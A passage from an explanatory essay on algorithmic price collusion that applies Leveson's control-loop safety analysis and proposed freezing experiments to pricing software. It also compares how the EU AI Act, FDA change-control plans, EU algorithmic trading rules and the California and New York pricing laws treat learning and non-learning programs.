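In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the engineer Nancy Leveson offers a way to examine the whole loop. She argues that accidents in complex systems often happen even though every part works as designed, and she treats safety as a problem of control. People, organisations and machines each act on a model of the system and receive feedback about it. An accident happens when together they fail to keep the system within safe limits. An investigator therefore maps who or what controls each part, what information they have, and how a control could come too late, stop too soon or be missing.

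In the earlier example, two analysts each set next week's floor 0.5 above the rival's price. The safe limit might be that a floor must not rise merely because the rival's has risen. An inspector using Leveson's approach would ask who may change the floor, and find that one analyst can do it alone. The inspector would then ask what evidence the analyst uses, and find only a single price from Sunday night, with nothing about costs or why the rival's price went up. Each analyst's picture of the market is wrong in the same way, because it leaves out the other analyst's instruction. The inspector would also ask how often the floor changes and who would notice if it kept rising.

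Asking these questions could reveal the problem in the first week. Suppose a regret auditor somehow knew how much each seller would have sold at every other price, judged each week separately, and failed any seller whose regret exceeded 1 per round. With one customer per round and prices in steps of 0.5, neither seller would fail until week 6, when both charge 7.50.

*Algorithmic collusion* warns of the same kind of loop. Firms that keep adjusting their programs in response to each other's can drift towards collusion even if people make every adjustment. Each change may look like a reasonable reaction to the market.

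The approach has its own drawbacks. It produces a diagram and a list of weaknesses instead of a score, and two inspectors might draw the diagram differently. It also suits an airline better than a market, because someone at an airline is responsible for the safety of the whole system. No one at either toaster shop is responsible for keeping both prices low, so the marketplace or a public authority would have to do that.

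### Freezing one thing at a time

An experiment could show more directly what is adapting. Researchers would take many similar markets with drifting prices, leave some alone for comparison, and hold one part of the sellers' loops fixed in each of the others.

| Held fixed | What the researchers would do | What adapts if the drift stops |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or table | Switch off the program's own updates | The program, through its parameters |
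| Context or memory | Supply the same notes and old price record each time, but the rival's latest price as usual | The program, through what it remembers |
| Human settings | Bar staff from changing the floor, the instructions or the choice of program | The people who retune it |
| Retraining | Keep the current version in use | The developer's cycle of data and releases |

The researchers should look at whether prices keep changing, because a high price can outlast the learning that produced it. They would also need to wait longer than one retraining cycle. If two parts can each keep prices moving, freezing only one won't stop the movement, so in some markets the researchers should freeze every part except one.

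Freezing one seller's floor but not the other's would test for co-adaptation. If A's analyst stops changing the floor and B's floor soon stops rising too, B was responding to A. Repeating the test with B's floor frozen would show whether A was also responding to B.

If switching off the program's updates or memory stopped the drift everywhere, that would support the view that learning happens inside the algorithm. If prices kept drifting until staff stopped changing the settings, a test of the program alone would have missed the cause, as the loop view predicts. Someone who thinks the difference is one of degree would expect several parts to contribute to the drift, each at its own speed. No result could count against the view that there is no formal line, because everything on the list can be described as part of a larger state.

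Existing studies cover parts of this. Eschenbaum and colleagues come closest to covering the program's own updates, since they compared the same tables with learning off and on. Fish and colleagues erased a language model's notes while its weights stayed frozen. For human settings, Keppo and colleagues added an instruction to avoid tacit collusion, without saying how, and prices fell to between about 1.03 and 1.05, close to cost and below the competitive level. The weights had not changed, so a certificate for the model alone would not have covered the instruction, which mattered most. For revision by firms, *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) models two short-sighted firms that change the form of their pricing algorithms over time, but it is theoretical and does not test deployed software.

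Running the whole experiment on deployed systems would be slow. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports a method that settles faster than Q-learning but still needs 50,000 periods, which is more than five and a half years of hourly prices. A firm that froze its software could also lose money whenever costs or demand changed, and would have little reason to produce evidence that might be used against it. Two rivals that agreed to freeze their pricing software might appear to be colluding. A supplier with customers in hundreds of separate markets could run the experiment most easily, but it would have to stop those customers from changing their settings.

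## Where laws and regulators have drawn the line

Lawmakers have had to decide which software their rules cover without waiting for experiments like these. Three of the toaster programs help show where each law draws the line: the hand-written rule whose price floor an analyst resets every week, the rule that averages the rival's last three prices, and the network that a developer trained and then froze.

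### The European Union's AI Act

Most of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, concerns "AI systems". Article 3 defines these as machine-based systems that have some autonomy, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions.

*Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (European Commission, 2025) interprets the word "may" in the definition to mean that a program can be an AI system without learning anything after its release. The Commission treats inference as essential, and it considers how developers built a system as well as what the system does in use. A network qualifies if its developers trained it on data, even if it never changes afterwards. Programs that only carry out rules "defined solely by natural persons" fall outside the definition.

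The frozen toaster network is therefore an AI system, but the retuned rule is not, because people chose both the rule and every new floor. The averaging rule probably isn't one either, since the Commission excludes simple predictors, such as using last week's average temperature to predict tomorrow's. This line is close to Werner's, which depends on where a policy came from, and much further from the feedback criterion.

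The automatic A/B tester is a learner by the feedback criterion, but the Commission mentions trial-and-error strategies among the "classical heuristics" that fall outside the Act. It also describes reinforcement learning, which it places inside the Act, as learning by trial and error, so a firm could argue that the tester is covered or that it isn't.

The guidelines have similar problems elsewhere. The Commission counts search methods as AI techniques, yet it excludes a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the positions. It also excludes programs that use machine learning if a basic statistical rule could perform as well. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected to an earlier draft in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

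Whether a program counts as an AI system makes little difference for most programs, because the European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the EU AI Act. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses such as ranking job applicants, but not to pricing toasters.

The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess it before selling it and again after any *substantial modification*. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If the system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications. The provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into the system's later inputs.

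Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and its documents say the model will update itself every night within stated limits. Those updates need no new assessment. If the company's staff retrain a frozen version to choose which employees to dismiss, the company has to assess the system again because its purpose has changed. Within the high-risk category, then, the need for a new assessment depends on whether the provider planned the change, not on whether a person or a program carries it out. But a rule that people wrote and retune by hand never enters the category, however often they change it.

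The definition has applied since 2 February 2025, when the Act's first prohibitions took effect. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties through the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU laws on particular products, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Companies therefore already need to know whether their software is an AI system, but the rules on high-risk systems that continue to learn don't apply yet.

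### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once drew a line much like the ordinary definition of a learner. In a 2019 discussion paper, it called an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result whenever it receives the same input and does not change with use, and "adaptive" if it changes its behaviour through a defined learning process.

The locked category has the same weakness as other definitions based on a changing response, because whether a system fits depends on what counts as its input. A heart monitor that sounds an alarm when the average of a patient's last three readings exceeds 120 is locked only if "input" means all three readings. By the same reasoning, a language model whose input includes its own old notes could count as locked.

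The FDA's current approach depends much less on this distinction. In 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. In its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely effects. In the December 2024 edition, the agency explained that a plan can cover changes that software makes automatically, changes that involve human decisions, or both.

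Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a monitor whose frozen network gives each patient a risk score, with an alarm at 0.70.

1. The plan allows the software to move the alarm level anywhere between 0.60 and 0.80, once a month, separately for each hospital.
2. Before each move, the new level must catch at least 95% of emergencies in patient data that played no part in choosing it.
3. The manufacturer sets out the benefits and risks, such as nurses ignoring an alarm that sounds too often, and how it will reduce those risks.
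4. The FDA reviews the plan and authorises it with the monitor.
5. A later move to 0.65 that passes the test needs no new application. A move to 0.55, or to 0.65 without the test, is outside the plan and will probably need one.

In Abel and colleagues' terms, the manufacturer has to write down a basis and a learning rule before the device goes on sale, so an outsider no longer has to guess which basis the designer had in mind. The FDA recommends listing only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It regards automatic changes as more complex to review and suggests "guardrails" around them. Changes can be expected once a year or less, which the FDA describes as leaving a device "primarily 'locked'", or as often as continuously.

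The guidance covers only devices that contain an AI model, so it would apply to the frozen network but not to a simple alarm that sounds at a heart rate of 120. A manufacturer that lowers this threshold to 110 must still follow the general device rules, which usually require a new authorisation if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The 2022 statute also lets the FDA approve change plans for devices without AI. The same general rules apply to an alarm that averages three readings, but its average changes with every reading without anyone modifying the device.

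The FDA also guards against gradual drift. Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan, unless the FDA has cleared the modified version in a later application. This prevents a series of small permitted changes from lowering the standard for the next device.

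This system regulates the loop, including the people in it, but only one manufacturer's loop at a time. That is reasonable for heart monitors, because manufacturers don't compete by responding to each other's alarm levels. It would work less well for toaster prices. If each seller had a plan that allowed price floors from 5 to 7, the two analysts who add 0.5 to each other's prices would reach 7 in the fifth week without violating either plan. The plans would at least stop the rise there until someone applied for permission to go higher.

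### Algorithmic trading in Europe

EU rules on algorithmic trading make no exception for simple programs. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's financial markets regulator, describes an algorithm as "a computerised set of instructions or rules" that by itself determines at least one feature of an order, such as its price, timing or size. All three hard cases fit this description. The rules still apply if a trader approves each order, because the program has chosen part of it.

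The briefing is not binding. It explains two binding laws, the MiFID II directive and a technical standard called RTS 6, neither of which mentions AI. The AI Act adds little here because trading is not currently on its high-risk list, although the EU reviews that list every year.

A firm must test its algorithms before using them and again after every material change. ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, its risks or its compliance with the rules. Its examples include changing how the program sets a price, changing a risk threshold and retraining a machine-learning component. The firm must therefore test again after retuning a rule or retraining a network, but not when a moving average takes in a new price, because nobody has modified the program.

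This is harder to apply to a program that updates itself after every trade. A Q-learning program might lower one estimate slightly without changing any of its orders, and retesting it after every such update would be absurd. After thousands of updates, though, it might trade quite differently. ESMA warns firms that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested, but it doesn't say how many are too many. The warning applies equally to changes people make. An employee who raises a position limit by 1% every week will have raised it by 68% after a year.

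The rules also restrict what a program can do, however it works. Firms must block orders that exceed limits on price, value or volume, and traders must not be able to override these blocks on their own. If a program splits a large order into small ones, ESMA expects the firm to check their running total too, to catch programs stuck in a loop. Knight Capital's program failed in a very similar way. A law limited to learning programs would not have covered Knight's faulty code, because it did not learn.

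Firms remain responsible for software they buy. They must also validate their systems every year, and their compliance staff need a general understanding of how the algorithms work. Britain kept its own version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU, and its Financial Conduct Authority published a review of firms' algorithmic trading controls in August 2025.

### Pricing laws in California and New York

California's new law, in force since January 2026, applies whether or not a pricing algorithm learns. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 325* (2025) defines a "common pricing algorithm" as "any methodology", software or not, that two or more persons use and that uses competitors' data to influence a price or commercial term. If both toaster sellers rent the bare rule from one company, they are using a common pricing algorithm, because the rule uses the rival's price. They still are if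 an analyst retunes the rule, if it averages three prices, or if a frozen network replaces it.

Using such an algorithm is not illegal in itself, but it becomes illegal as part of an agreement or conspiracy to restrain trade, or if the person who uses or distributes it coerces someone else into adopting its recommendations. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) that the statute does not define "coerce". The firm thinks ordinary users of the software are less likely targets.

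The legislators had learning programs in mind. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 325* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft, contrasted machine-learning algorithms with older rule-based systems and argued that reinforcement learning in particular can sustain high prices without an explicit agreement. That draft defined a common pricing algorithm as any process or rule, "including a process derived from machine learning". The final text drops the reference to machine learning, but this changed little because "any process or rule" already covered rules that involve no learning.

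In a more important change, the final version requires an agreement or coercion. The draft would have made it illegal for a firm to use a common pricing algorithm if it knew, or should have known, that someone else was using it for similar products, so two sellers who knowingly rented the same software could have broken the law without agreeing to anything.

The committee also quoted the US Department of Justice, which told the court in the tenants' case against RealPage that whether firms fix prices through software or by talking to each other "should be of no legal significance". This is a good argument when there is a scheme to automate, but it does not help with Ezrachi and Stucke's digital eye scenario, where nobody has agreed to anything.

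California has made it easier to start a case under its competition law. A complaint now only has to make a conspiracy plausible, and need not rule out that the firms acted independently. More cases may therefore reach the stage where plaintiffs can demand internal documents, which could include the records of settings, overrides and software versions that outsiders need to work out who was adapting to whom.

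New York's 2025 law is narrower and covers only residential rents (Ziser Smith, *AB 325 and SB 763*). It targets software that coordinates landlords by collecting their data, processing it and recommending rents or other terms. A spreadsheet that averaged the landlords' rents and added 3% could probably fall under the law as easily as a neural network. Both states look at how the software connects competitors, so a firm can't avoid the law by showing that its program never learns.

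### Regulating programs, changes and effects

| Regime | Hand-written rule that people retune | Rule that averages recent inputs | Network with frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Outside | Probably outside | Inside, but few duties unless the use is high-risk |
| US medical devices | New authorisation if a change could significantly affect safety, unless a plan covers it | General device rules; a new average is not a modification | As for the retuned rule, with specific guidance on change plans |
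| EU algorithmic trading | Covered; retest after material changes | Covered; a new average is not a modification | Covered; retest after retraining |
| California AB 325 | Illegal only if competitors share it and there is agreement or coercion | Same | Same |
| New York rent law | Depends on whether it coordinates landlords | Same | Same |

Whether the AI Act applies depends first on how developers built the program. This lets a supplier know before a sale whether the law applies, since later use can't change how the system was built. There is also some reason to ask more of suppliers of trained networks, since nobody chose a network's individual responses. The drawback is that two pricing programs can have different legal status even if they always set identical prices.

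The FDA, the EU's trading rules on retesting and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems all regulate the process of change. A test goes out of date in the same way whether an analyst, an engineer or a line of code makes the next change. This approach fits the loop view best, and it means regulators don't have to decide whether a program learns. But it depends on somebody noticing that small changes have added up.

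The limits on trading orders come closest to regulating outcomes. They are useful because no one has to classify the program or predict how it will fail. A brokerage can set them because it can decide in advance how much it is willing to trade, but an authority that wanted to cap toaster prices in the same way would need to know what toasters should cost.

California and New York regulate dealings between competitors. Firms are generally free to charge high prices independently, and a law against high prices themselves would make courts regulate prices. If two sellers bought Q-learning programs from different suppliers, and the programs settled on high prices as such programs did in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, neither state's law would make that illegal without an agreement or coercion. The AI Act would classify both programs as AI systems but would not impose its high-risk duties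 on them.
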